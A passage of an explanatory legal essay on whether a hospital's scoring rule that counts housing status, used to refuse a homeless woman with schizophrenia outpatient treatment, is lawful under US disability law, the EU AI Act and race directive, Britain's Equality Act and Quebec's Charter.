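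The hospital's best defence is that it refused the woman treatment because she had nowhere to keep her medicine, a problem any poor person might have. American courts have disagreed about similar arguments in housing cases. In *Salute v. Stratford Greens* (1998), a federal appeals court held that landlords did not have to accommodate disabled tenants' poverty. In *Giebeler v. M&B Associates* (2003), another appeals court required a landlord to relax its financial rules for a man who could not work because of AIDS. The woman can at least show that she lost her flat because of her illness, which gives her a stronger case than someone with the same illness who lost her home in a fire.

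Unequal effects on disabled people aren't always illegal either. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), Tennessee had cut the number of hospital days its Medicaid programme covered from 20 to 14 a year. About 27% of disabled patients who used hospital services needed more than 14 days, compared with 8% of other patients. The Supreme Court allowed the cut because disabled patients still had meaningful access to the same 14 days. The woman could reply that, unlike those patients, she got no treatment at all.

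HHS narrowed its disability rules in November 2026, but the change the National Women's Law Center describes in *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration’s Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination Protections* (2026) concerns people with gender dysphoria.

A few American jurisdictions protect homeless people directly. Rhode Island's 2012 law gives them a right to emergency medical care without discrimination based on housing status, but that right would not help a patient seeking outpatient treatment. Washington, DC, added homeless status to its human rights law in 2022. A patient there could challenge an algorithm's use of housing in its score without relying on her race or diagnosis.

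### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act lists the triage of patients in emergency care as a high-risk use of AI. It also lists deciding who is eligible for essential public services, including health care, when a public authority or someone acting on its behalf uses an AI system to do so.

Refusing an outpatient treatment isn't emergency triage, so the woman's case would depend on the second category. A public hospital that turns away everyone below a cut-off seems to be deciding eligibility, though it might argue that it is only choosing a suitable treatment. A private clinic acting on its own behalf would probably fall outside this category. The Act also excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, so it might not cover a hand-made points table, although the American regulation would.

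Developers of high-risk systems must manage the risks these systems pose, check the training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. A hospital must assign competent staff to oversee the system and tell patients that it is using it. Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The woman could ask for an explanation of what part the score played in the decision to refuse her treatment.

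These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date could apply if the score counts as a medical device.

Even then, the Act won't directly settle whether a hospital may count housing. A European directive from 2000 prohibits racial discrimination in health care, including neutral rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. If counting housing did that, the hospital would have to show that the rule was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Avoiding wasted treatment is probably a legitimate aim, but refusing her treatment is hard to call necessary when storage and a nurse's visits might have been enough.

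The EU has no equivalent directive on disability in health care, so that claim depends more on national law. Some countries also protect poor people directly. Since 2016, for example, France has prohibited discrimination based on vulnerability due to a person's economic situation.

### Britain's socio-economic duty

Section 1 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires certain public bodies, when they make strategic decisions, to have due regard to reducing the inequalities that result from socio-economic disadvantage. The duty has been in force in Scotland since 2018 and in Wales since 2021, and covers health boards in both. In England, the government was still gathering evidence in 2025 on how to bring it into force.

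The duty would apply when a Scottish health board decided to adopt the score across its clinics, but not when a doctor used it to refuse one patient. The board would have to consider how the score would affect poor patients and whether it could reduce the harm, for example by storing their medicines. It could still adopt the score after considering this properly. The woman could ask a court to review the board's decision, but could not sue for damages for a breach of this duty.

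Her disability claim is stronger, and she could also bring it in England. Under section 15 of the same Act, a hospital that knows, or should know, about a patient's disability must not treat her unfavourably because of something that arises from it, unless doing so is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If she lost the flat because of her schizophrenia, living in the shelter arguably arises from her disability. She wouldn't have to prove that the hospital treats disabled patients worse on average, and the hospital couldn't fully answer her claim by showing that other poor patients lack storage too.

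A court deciding whether the refusal was proportionate would consider whether the hospital could have achieved its aim in a less harmful way. The hospital would need to explain why it did not try the $200 of support. It has a separate duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled patients. The unequal refusal rates between racial groups could support a claim of indirect discrimination, which involves a similar proportionality test.

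### Social condition in Quebec

Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms prohibits discrimination based on "social condition". Courts there have understood this as a person's place in society, as shown by factors such as income, occupation and education. The province's human rights commission counted homelessness as a social condition in a 2009 report on how Montreal police treated homeless people.

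The woman would have to show that the hospital excluded her from a service, that her social condition contributed to the exclusion, and that this impaired her right to equal treatment. The score would help her prove it, because she could use the hospital's own formula to show that she would have passed the cut-off if she had had a flat. A doctor who privately thought "she won't come back" might leave no evidence.

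The hospital could then try to justify the refusal. The leading Canadian case on blanket standards is *Grismer* (1999), in which British Columbia refused a driving licence to a man who lacked part of his field of vision. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that the province could insist on safe driving, but held that it should have tested him individually because it had not shown that individual testing would cause undue hardship.

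If a court applied the same reasoning, the hospital could require patients to have a reasonable prospect of finishing treatment. But it would have to assess what this patient could manage and offer help up to the point of undue hardship. Since the help costs $200 a patient, the hospital would find it hard to claim hardship. A transplant centre would have a stronger defence, since another patient could use the organ. If the hospital had stored her medicine and sent the nurse, and she still had little chance of finishing treatment, it might lawfully refuse her even in Quebec.
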